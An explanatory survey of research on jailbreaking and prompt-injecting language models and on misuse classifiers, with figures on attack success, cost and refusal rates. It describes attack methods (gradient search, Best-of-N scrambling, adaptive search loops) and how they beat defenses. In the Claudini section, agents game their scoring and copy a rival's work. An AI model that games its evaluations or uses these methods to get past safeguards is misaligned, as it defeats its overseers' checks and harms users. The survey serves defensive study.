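*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced GCG, an attack that appends a short string of tokens to a harmful request. GCG uses the model's gradients, which estimate how each change to the string would affect the output, to choose replacements that make a compliant answer more likely. A standard run tests 512 candidates in each of 500 rounds, or 256,000 in total, to produce a 20-token string. The attacker needs a copy of the model to compute the gradients, and the string usually looks like gibberish.

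*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) introduced PAIR, a method in which one language model writes jailbreaks for another, reads the replies and revises its prompts. PAIR needs no access to the target's internals and often succeeded within 20 queries, but it rarely succeeded against Llama 2 or the first two generations of Claude.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues randomly scrambled letters and changed capitalization in 159 harmful requests, sending up to 10,000 versions of each. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain wording, 41% when sent 100 versions of each, and 78% when sent 10,000. OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 50% when sent 100 versions of each, at a cost of $9.

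They fitted the relation between the number of attempts *N* and the attack success rate (ASR) with a power law:

−log(ASR) = *a* *N*^(−*b*)

Here *a* describes how well the model resists a single attempt, and *b* describes how quickly extra attempts help the attacker. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet give *a* ≈ 3.2 and *b* ≈ 0.28 with natural logarithms. With these values, the formula predicts a success rate of 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000. Raising the rate from 78% to 88% takes ten times as many attempts.

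If every request had the same chance of success on each attempt, a 41% success rate after 100 attempts would imply more than 99% after 1,000. The much slower observed rise fits Feng and colleagues' model, in which some requests have a far lower chance of success than others. The prediction for 100,000 attempts is rough. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success rates don't follow a clean power law, although Hughes and colleagues could forecast them after a tenfold increase in attempts with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

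*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a Best-of-N result is meaningful only if the prompt or the target's behavior varies between attempts. When Hughes and colleagues sent the same requests repeatedly with the model's randomness turned off, 500 attempts were little more effective than one.

### Twelve defenses and a common search loop

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses. In all their attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes candidate inputs, scores them by how the defended system responds, selects the most promising and updates the search. Coverage-guided fuzzing works in much the same way, but uses newly reached code instead of a score to select inputs.

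They ran the loop in four ways and chose whichever seemed most likely to work against each defense:

- **Gradients:** they used GCG against one defense.
- **Reinforcement learning:** they trained a language model to write attacks, in 32 sessions of five attempts for each target. The model could read how the defense worked.
- **Search:** Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising attacks, eight at a time, while another model scored the results from 1 to 10. Each search could make up to 800 queries.
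- **People:** more than 500 contestants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

Three of the defenses rely on prompting. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay it special attention, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Attacks in static tests succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. RPO adds a safety prompt that its designers optimized against known jailbreaks, but a reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against it 98% of the time.

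Three other defenses train the model itself on examples of attacks. Static attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time in its designers' tests, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. Attacks trained with reinforcement learning succeeded in every test of StruQ, often by imitating instructions from the system's operator. They also succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defense. Best-of-N, which makes random changes, had reached only 52% against Circuit Breakers even with 10,000 attempts per request, so that result greatly overstated the defense's strength against an attacker that learns.

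Four defenses are separate filters that try to detect prompt injections. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, and Google's Model Armor is proprietary. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model behind the filter, the search succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and at least 90% of the time against each of the other three.

The last two defenses depend on a secret. Data Sentinel tells a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the suspicious text. If the detector fails to repeat the key, it is presumed to have been hijacked. Its designers reported that it caught almost all attacks. Attacks developed with reinforcement learning got the detector to repeat the key while still switching the model to the attacker's task. The model performed that task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

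MELON runs an AI agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defense worked and 95% with that information.

### How many queries the defenses cost an attacker

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how long it would last. But they recorded the number of queries before the first bypass on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools such as email and calendars. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

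| Defense | Static attack success | Search success | Median queries to first bypass | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
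| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard was the most effective defense. It raised the median successful search from 13 queries to 46, and the real difference is larger because the medians exclude failed searches. But 46 queries is still very few for an automated attacker, and the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard as without it. The prompting defenses barely reduced the number of tasks completed, but they gave almost no protection on this model.

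A static test would have given perfect scores to PIGuard, MELON, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no defense, because the static attack never worked against any of them. The adaptive search succeeded against the undefended GPT-5 Mini 75% of the time, with a median of 58 queries. Choosing a more resistant model helped about as much as adding PIGuard to Gemini, and the GPT-5 Mini agent still completed 72% of its ordinary tasks.

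Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defenses add no robustness, which seems too strong for GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate on that model from 75% to 47%, the lowest rate for any combination they tested. With about 80 scenarios, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. They expect a bigger search budget to raise the success rate, and they may be right, since they ran only one search per scenario.

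The contestants beat all 40 of their challenges. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Much of this advantage came from having so many people try. Three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The contest also produced one result that favors a defense, MELON. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it, so the average number of submissions per success rose from about nine to 250. But this comparison used a single pair of tasks, and the contest data are noisy. In another challenge, 9.3% of submissions beat an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash and 23.8% beat the same model protected by PromptGuard. The filter almost certainly didn't help the attackers,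 so contestants probably put different amounts of effort and skill into different challenges.

### Eight defenses for AI agents

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study from earlier that year, reached a similar conclusion. It tested eight defenses on 100 prompt injections. Three of the defenses detect attacks, four change the model's input and one trains the model on examples of attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against each defense.

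Zhan and colleagues tested perplexity filtering, which blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability. The filter caught 65% of the strings generated by ordinary GCG. They then adapted the attack by switching to an algorithm that writes more natural text, and the filter caught only 1%. On one of their two agents, the attack's success rate rose from 24% to 76%.

A detector from Protect AI caught 61% of the original prompt injections. After Zhan and colleagues optimized the attacks to fool the detector as well as the agent, it caught 1% of them on one agent and 10% on the other.

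Zhan and colleagues tested agents that used small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, and their attacks needed full access to both the agent and the defense. Nasr and colleagues' results are stronger evidence because their search worked on much larger models and didn't need gradients. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defense by itself, so a combination of several detectors might be harder to fool.

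### What the attacker learns from each reply

An attacker who makes 15 attempts might succeed through persistence alone, so *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separated the effect of repeated attempts from the effect of learning from earlier replies. It tested three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against one another in 21 scenarios, such as getting a coding assistant to reveal another user's password. The attacking model could read each reply before trying again, but the defending model had no memory of earlier rounds.

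Across 945 contests, the attacker succeeded in 0.3% within one round, 5.1% within five and 11.4% within 15. The rate was still rising when the contests ended, so more rounds would probably have pushed it higher. For individual defenders, it rose from 0–1% in the first round to between 7.9% and 16.8% by the last. An earlier version by Jain and colleagues, for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, gave slightly higher final rates, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

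In a further test, some attackers got the same 15 attempts but could not see their earlier attempts or the replies. Attackers with this information won 13 of 36 contests, and attackers without it won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but 11 wins to none is still a clear difference. Best-of-N can succeed without feedback because it makes hundreds or thousands of attempts, whereas these attackers had only 15.

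All the contests together took about 104 machine-hours and 110 million tokens, counting both sides, or roughly an hour and a million tokens per success. An attacker could use less time and fewer tokens by concentrating on the easier scenarios, since the attackers never succeeded in six of the 21.

Jain and colleagues also found simple measures that helped. One was a paragraph in the defender's instructions warning it to distrust late additions that contradict the original material. Across six scenarios, it reduced attackers' successes from 110 of 270 contests to 70. It eliminated all 23 successes in the two scenarios where attackers had relied on fabricated authority, but attackers extracted the password as often as before. The paragraph thus acted as an enumerative defense, since it stopped a kind of deception it described but missed another.

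Multi-turn attacks don't always succeed more often than single-turn attacks. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that more than half of the commercial models tested had a gap of at least 15 percentage points between single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates. But all three of Amazon's Nova models went against this pattern, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate, about 8%. A defender who tests only one kind of attack could rank a model too high or too low.

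### AI agents that write attack algorithms

In these tests, people designed the search method, even when a language model wrote the individual attacks. *Claudini* (2026) automated the design as well. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, started with 33 earlier attack methods, their past results and a program for scoring new ones. It wrote a new algorithm, tested it, read the result and tried again, usually without human help. The algorithms belong to the same family as GCG and need access to the target's gradients.

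One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model OpenAI released to classify messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Every algorithm was limited to 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per attack. The best earlier method got 48% of the requests classified as safe, while the best algorithms from two agent runs achieved 75% and 80%.

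These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the winner of each 100-algorithm run by its score on the same 40 requests. They picked the best earlier method from 33 candidates in a similar way. Selection alone still can't explain a gap as large as 32 successes to 19.

A second experiment is better evidence that the agents had improved the search itself. They developed algorithms for making three small models produce random sequences of text. The researchers then used these algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger model trained to resist it. The best algorithms succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the strongest earlier method after automatic tuning. The attack only had to make the model output a chosen word, which is easier than making an agent carry out a series of actions.

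The agents depended heavily on earlier research. In the random-text task, the score measured how far the model was from producing the desired text, with zero being perfect. Opus 4.6 reached 0.12 with the full library but 2.12 when it started with GCG alone, even though it could search the internet. Most of its progress came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings.

The agents also exploited the scoring. After running out of real improvements, one agent made its attack strings longer than the rules allowed and searched for random starting points that happened to score well. Its score improved on the training request but not on the others. Another agent noticed a rival using the same computers and tried to copy its solutions, so the researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

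*Claudini* shows that agents can make known attacks more effective, but there is little sign so far of new kinds of attack. Opus 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models, and the researchers treat their results as a lower bound. They also published the new algorithms, so the next agent or attacker can start from a better set of attacks.

### Whether real attackers have the same advantages

A real attacker might have less money and worse access than these researchers had, but would not need much money to run the attacks. Half of the successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro needed no more than 46 queries, whichever defense was in place. A graphics processor sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish one of *Claudini*'s attacks on the safety classifier in about 12 minutes. Developing the methods cost much more, but attackers can download many of them for free.

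Attackers don't need much skill either. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) tested programs that learn which known jailbreaks to use. Across 15 models, the better programs succeeded about half the time even when the researchers left them only the ten worst of 70 jailbreaks. Choosing among those ten without learning succeeded about 20% of the time.

A more serious objection is that the attackers in these studies had better access than many real attackers would. *Claudini* and Zhan and colleagues used gradients, which companies don't provide for their private models. Nasr and colleagues didn't need gradients for their search, but they could see each filter's confidence score. A real service may reveal only that it refused a request, and the sender of a malicious email may never learn what the recipient's AI assistant did with it. In the control test by Jain and colleagues, the attacker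 won none of 36 contests, which suggests that an attacker with so little feedback would do badly on a small budget.

Attackers can often get the missing feedback by practicing on filters whose weights are public, or by signing up for the same assistant as the victim and sending malicious emails to themselves. Jain and colleagues replayed successful series of attacks to test how well such practice carries over. The replays worked 67% of the time against the model they had originally beaten, but only 12% against other models. Practice is therefore most useful to attackers who know which model the victim uses.

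The transfer rate also varied between models. Attacks developed on GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 72% of replays and against Opus 4.6 in 3%. These figures may underestimate what better methods can do. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that needs only the target's replies and transfers to new models without further training. Although it was not tailored to either defense, it also did considerably better than earlier methods against a model that combined Circuit Breakers with a separate detector.

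The research tests also let attackers fail without consequences, which is unrealistic. Nobody banned an account or read the logs during a search of up to 800 queries. As with web firewalls, banning accounts after 20 failures would hinder blind guessing much more than a guided search. Best-of-N would need 500 accounts to make 10,000 attempts, while a search that takes 46 queries would need three.

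A defender that remembers earlier attempts can also make the search harder. In another experiment by Jain and colleagues, letting the defending model see previous rounds cut the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%. That attacker was wrongly told that the defender had no memory, but attackers with accurate instructions succeeded only 15% of the time. Companies that run the largest models can also watch accounts for repeated failures and use private misuse classifiers, which attackers cannot download. None of these studies measured how long an attacker would last against both.

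## Misuse classifiers on deployed AI models

Companies that run the largest AI models screen their traffic with private misuse classifiers, separate models that check inputs or outputs for prohibited content. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example and the strongest evidence that a pattern-based defense can last. In a public test in February 2025, hundreds of people spent about 3,700 hours attacking them and found one universal jailbreak. A year later, an automated attack that had taken months to develop found another universal jailbreak for about $330.

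### From written rules to a classifier

The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of the kinds of content the classifier should allow and block. A constitution on chemical weapons, for example, allows explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic turns such a list into training data:

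1. A language model that has not learned to refuse requests writes questions in every category, with harmless and harmful answers.
2. Language models and other tools translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new attacks.
4. Anthropic adds ordinary questions collected from contractors, so that the classifier learns what to leave alone.

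Anthropic then trains language models on the labeled examples. The first system had two classifiers. One checked the user's message, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it. After every token, the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold.

Like other learned classifiers, these are enumerative defenses, but the output classifier has an advantage over a web firewall because it checks for the dangerous information itself instead of the form of the attack. An attacker who rewords the question must also get an answer that looks harmless. In a sample of prompts from human attackers, 14% succeeded against a model with safety training alone, 2% after the input classifier was added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

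In a separate test on computer-generated jailbreaks, the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. If every attempt had a 4.4% chance, an attacker would need about 23 attempts on average to get one harmful answer. Sharma and colleagues accept that some answers will leak and concentrate on universal jailbreaks, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice can't tell which answers are right. In their example, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting all ten answers for a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes one independent try per step, which favors the defender, but it shows why a jailbreak that works on every question is much more dangerous than a single lucky answer.

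### Closing a gap between question and answer

Later attackers got past the two classifiers by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. The disguise worked much like a parsing mismatch, because the attacker could decode the answer but the output classifier, which didn't see the question, could not.

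Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the older pair of classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the question and answer together. It needed 50% more computing than the pair, so they added a first check that needs much less.

A linear probe can check for misuse with little extra computation because it reuses activations, the internal values a language model computes for each token as it generates text. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. For one open model of 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

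Training the probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole conversation, and the probe has to judge a conversation before it ends. Suppose two conversations have the same harmless opening and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening toward 50%. Cunningham and colleagues average the score over 16 tokens to get *z̄ₜ* at position *t*, and then weight the error at that position by

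*wₜ* = exp(*z̄ₜ*/τ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄ₛ*/τ)

where the sum runs over all positions in the conversation and τ controls how strongly the weight favors high scores. Positions that the probe considers harmless get little weight, so it can give the opening a low score without much penalty. A confident false alarm gets a lot of weight, which is appropriate because one alarm can end a conversation.

In the production version, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger exchange classifier. The final decision uses a nearly equal mix of the two scores. Combining them worked better than using either alone because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

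### The cost to ordinary users

Anthropic's first prototype classifier refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it useless as a product. Compared with a model without classifiers, the next version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% and roughly 1% extra computing for the production version.

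The new design probably accounts for less of the fall in refusals than those figures suggest. When Cunningham and colleagues retrained the old two-classifier design, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The earlier 0.38% was also a rough estimate, based on 5,000 conversations and not statistically significant. The saving in computing is much clearer, since the production version needs 3.5% as much as the retrained old design.

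A 0.05% refusal rate means 500 refusals in every million requests. Some of these are real misuse attempts, so the rate of wrongful refusals is below 0.05%. But wrongful refusals disproportionately affect people who work in the sensitive subjects. Sharma and colleagues saw a larger increase in wrongful refusals for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

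### One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours

Anthropic first tested the prototype in a bounty program, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months. Nobody got answers to all ten target questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Because the prototype had a 44% refusal rate, these results are weak evidence about any system a company could sell.

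The public test ran from February 3 to 10, 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with a protected model, trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method Anthropic considered borderline universal.

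The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although during a real attack it could update them or investigate the people who repeatedly triggered them.

The 3,700 hours are the total for all participants, or about 11 hours each, and the defense lasted less than a week. One success is too few to estimate the average time per jailbreak precisely. If universal jailbreaks turned up at a constant rate, the result would be consistent with an average of anywhere from about 700 to more than 100,000 hours. The rate probably wasn't constant, since participants were learning and Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day.

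Later bounty programs give a better idea of how long a successful attacker needs. Participants sent 695,000 queries to the retrained two-classifier system and found four universal jailbreaks, which they reported took an average of 27 hours each. Participants found one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. An intermediate version with two stages and no probe withstood its bounty program, but experts outside the program broke it with automated tools and considerable effort.

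Participants found no universal jailbreak for the production version in about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts. This is encouraging, but the test was too short to establish an improvement. At the earlier rate of four universal jailbreaks per 695,000 queries, a test of 198,000 queries would find none about a third of the time. Participants did find one lesser weakness, which they used to get answers to more than five of the eight questions.

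The classifiers can also make a successful jailbreak less useful. Cunningham and colleagues used a benchmark of difficult science questions to test two attacks that disguised the request and the answer. The model's score fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The wide gap suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

### Expert hours at the AI Security Institute

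Anthropic ran the tests above on its own product. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covers several companies' models. For biological misuse, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose 40-fold, from 10 minutes for the earlier model to more than seven hours for the later one.

The two times measure different tasks. For the first model, the testers found and applied a publicly known jailbreak, which got the model to comply with 98% of requests. For the second, they had to invent a complex new attack, which worked on 89% of requests. The 40-fold rise therefore shows that the second model resisted the published attacks and that experts needed about a working day to develop a new one. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes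 the change as a rise "between model generations", but the institute doesn't name the models or attribute them to one company.

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Protection differed between biological misuse and other topics, and it also differed about tenfold between two recent models from different companies on the same kind of request. More capable models were hardly any safer. Across the models in a public attack competition, a standard measure of capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defenses.

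Cyber misuse has been harder to block than biological misuse. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

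### The automated attack of February 2026

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that had found universal jailbreaks for both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5. The institute's paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, reports that the attack cost about $330 and used about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system, and cost about $210 and used about 800,000 queries against OpenAI's. The only information the attack received from each query was whether the classifier had blocked it.

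AISI scored the results by checking answers to new harmful questions for specific technical details. Against Anthropic's system, the average score rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% when the testers added basic prompting. Against OpenAI's, it reached 75.6%. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bounty program, and that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had succeeded with so little information.

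These query counts are far higher than those for the published defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke, where half of the successful searches against the best filter took 46 queries or fewer. The comparison somewhat overstates the strength of Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, because Nasr and colleagues could see the filters' confidence scores and needed only one success at a time. Still, the deployed classifiers made the attacker work much harder. But at about a twentieth of a cent each, the 660,000 queries cost less than hiring a security expert for two days.

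The $330 excludes most of the expense. AISI's researchers spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with their help. AISI withheld some details and all the working attacks. It says Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with less time and fewer queries. Both companies have since added countermeasures against this attack.

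AISI also ran the attack on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans and other enforcement. On ordinary accounts, so many flagged queries would probably have ended the search early.

### Watching the account instead of the message

When a classifier judges each message separately, an attacker can keep trying after each failure. A company can use those failures as evidence by counting flags across an account's whole history. Suppose half of the 660,000 queries set off the classifier and the company bans an account after 20 flags. The attacker would need about 16,500 accounts, which even at $1 each would cost 50 times as much as the queries.

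Ordinary users would rarely reach such a limit. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a user would average one flag per 2,000 messages. But flags aren't spread evenly across users, and a toxicologist could collect 20 in a week of legitimate work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that account enforcement is "a coarse tool" when the same knowledge has good and bad uses. OpenAI may monitor a suspicious account more closely, block more of its requests, or ban it, and it lets vetted biologists and security researchers apply for fewer restrictions.

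Monitoring is more useful here than with a web firewall, because the classifier is private and attackers have to search for jailbreaks on the company's own service, where every failed attempt leaves a record. The company needs to catch them during the search. Once they have a universal jailbreak, they can use it on new questions without setting off many more flags, or give it to someone whose account has a clean history.

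An attacker can also spread the search over many accounts, so AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across all traffic. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) found that a monitor that groups similar queries cut the success rate of AISI's attack from 77% to 0%, but attacks adapted to the monitor succeeded up to 100% of the time.

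### OpenAI's search for its own weaknesses

Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. At an illustrative price of $1 an hour, the search would have cost more than $700,000, over 3,000 times the cost of AISI's attack on GPT-5.

OpenAI's safeguards resemble Anthropic's. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower model that reasons about the company's policy decides whether to block them. The two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, also have classifiers that read their activations and can pause an answer while a second check runs.

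OpenAI used CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can each take hundreds of steps, to test the best jailbreak it had found. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model completed 10.0%. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and the jailbreak's success rate fell to zero.

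That zero applies only to the jailbreak OpenAI already knew about. The firewall results have the same weakness, because researchers tested the rules on the bypasses they had used to write them. AISI ran a harder test, attacking the safeguards over several rounds while OpenAI repaired them. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked on fixes for those specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

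AISI had much more information than an outside attacker would. It could read the exact policy, follow the monitoring model's reasoning and see the classifiers' decisions immediately. So its results are better evidence that weaknesses remained than of how quickly an outside attacker would find them.

In OpenAI's own tests on deliberately difficult examples, the monitoring system also did worse on cybersecurity, catching 80.6% of high-risk cases compared with 94.8% in biology. Finding a flaw in order to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit, so a stricter classifier also blocks more legitimate work. OpenAI accepted that tradeoff for Sol, whose cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Users whose requests are blocked can retry them on a less capable model.

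For GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, OpenAI put more effort into training the model itself to refuse. *Path to Astra* gives a refusal rate of 91.5% on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new automated searches. It trained the model to refuse more requests from users whom its systems had flagged as high-risk, so a flagged attacker may face a stricter model even without being banned.

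### The price of the weakest model

A strong classifier protects only the model it is attached to, and attackers can choose another model. FAR.AI's announcement *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of a universal jailbreak at $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that withstood the attacks.

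The low prices depend on how FAR.AI calculates them. For Grok, the lowest price for any subject is $102 in Timm and colleagues' technical report, while the announcement gives $24 for cybersecurity alone. According to the announcement, the $58 attack worked in every subject tested, although Timm and colleagues found no reusable jailbreak for biology. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar figures because the gap between the two weaker models and the two stronger ones is large under either calculation.

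FAR.AI attributes the gap to investment because every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other companies already defend against. That seems right for the attacks it tested, but copying those defenses wouldn't necessarily stop new ones, and FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

### Which results can be compared

| Test | Attackers' access | Budget | Success or stopping rule | Result |
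|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, prototype | System description, limited feedback | Over 3,000 hours | All ten questions, at half the usual detail | None |
| Anthropic, public test | Automatic grader | About 3,700 hours | All eight questions, within a week | One universal jailbreak |
| Cunningham and colleagues, retrained old design | Bounty program | 695,000 queries | All eight questions, at half the usual detail | Four, averaging 27 hours |
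| Cunningham and colleagues, production version | Bounty program | 1,736 hours, 198,000 attempts | Same | None |
| AISI, two models, biology | Expert testers | Time until success | First strong universal jailbreak | 10 minutes; over 7 hours |
| AISI, GPT-5.5, cyber | Expert testers | Time until success | All supplied malicious requests | 6 hours |
| AISI, automated, Anthropic | Blocked or not; no bans | $330, 660,000 queries | Score on new questions | 25.5%, or 68% with extra prompting |
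| AISI, automated, GPT-5 | Blocked or not; no bans | $210, 800,000 queries | Score on new questions | 75.6% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Developer's own search | 700,000 GPU-hours | Best jailbreak's success on cyber tasks | 10%, then 0% after fixes |
| AISI, GPT-5.6, cyber | Policy, monitor's reasoning, live decisions | Several rounds | Universal jailbreak | Found every round, often within hours |
| FAR.AI, four models | Fixed techniques | Estimated cost of search | Over 75% of requests in a subject | $58 to over $14,000 |

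FAR.AI's four results are comparable because it used the same attacks and threshold throughout. The two results from Cunningham and colleagues are also fairly comparable, although the bounty terms and questions changed between versions. AISI's two biology times are for the same kind of request, but they cover only one pair of models.

The 3,700 hours and the institute's seven hours are not directly comparable, because the 3,700 includes time spent by hundreds of people who failed, while the institute counted only the time of experts who succeeded. The 27-hour average is more comparable to the institute's figure because it also counts only successful attackers, but those attackers had different skills and targets from the institute's experts.

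AISI's automated results also don't show whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's classifiers are stronger. The attack on GPT-5 had to beat only an input classifier. The score against Anthropic's system more than doubled with extra prompting, so a low score may reflect a poor answer from the model as much as a strong classifier.

The three tests of GPT-5.6 Sol had very different results. FAR.AI's fixed techniques found no universal jailbreak, OpenAI's huge search found one that worked on a tenth of tasks, and AISI's experts kept finding new ones within hours. OpenAI's repairs may explain part of the difference, because FAR.AI published its results after the launch. But the methods also differed, since FAR.AI's attacks didn't adapt to the model's replies and AISI's testers could see inside the safeguards. The price of more than $14,000 is therefore a poor guide to what a skilled attacker would pay,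 especially one who learns how the classifiers make their decisions.

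## Structural controls under automated attack

AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers worked because each of its 660,000 queries had a small chance of helping. A structural control should reduce that chance to zero, so that more attempts don't improve the attacker's odds. Attackers can still succeed if the control doesn't cover what they want to do, if its builders made a mistake, or if someone has switched it off.

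### Hardening and removal

Some protections that look structural only make an attacker search longer. Operating systems, for example, load a program at a random place in memory, so an attacker who can corrupt its memory doesn't know where to aim. Suppose there are about 268 million (2²⁸) possible places, and the program moves after every wrong guess. An attacker making 1,000 guesses a second needs three days on average. But if another flaw reveals where the program is, the attacker needs only one attempt.

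Random placement is hardening because the attack remains possible and its difficulty depends on what the attacker knows. A parameterized query removes the attacker's ability to inject SQL into it, even if they can read its source code. A defense is hardening, rather than removal of a capability, if an attacker who knows the whole design and has unlimited attempts would eventually defeat it even if it was implemented without mistakes.

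Hardening can still help a lot. Random memory layouts are one likely reason PHP2Shell did so little damage to ordinary websites in its first week, while 24 firewalls with predictable layouts were compromised.

Several layers of hardening may add much less protection than they seem to. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing past each of three layers. Guessing past all three at once would take a billion attempts on average. If the attacker can tell when each layer is beaten and can build on that success, it takes about 3,000. A coverage-guided fuzzer can match four bytes in seconds for the same reason.

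### Memory-safe languages

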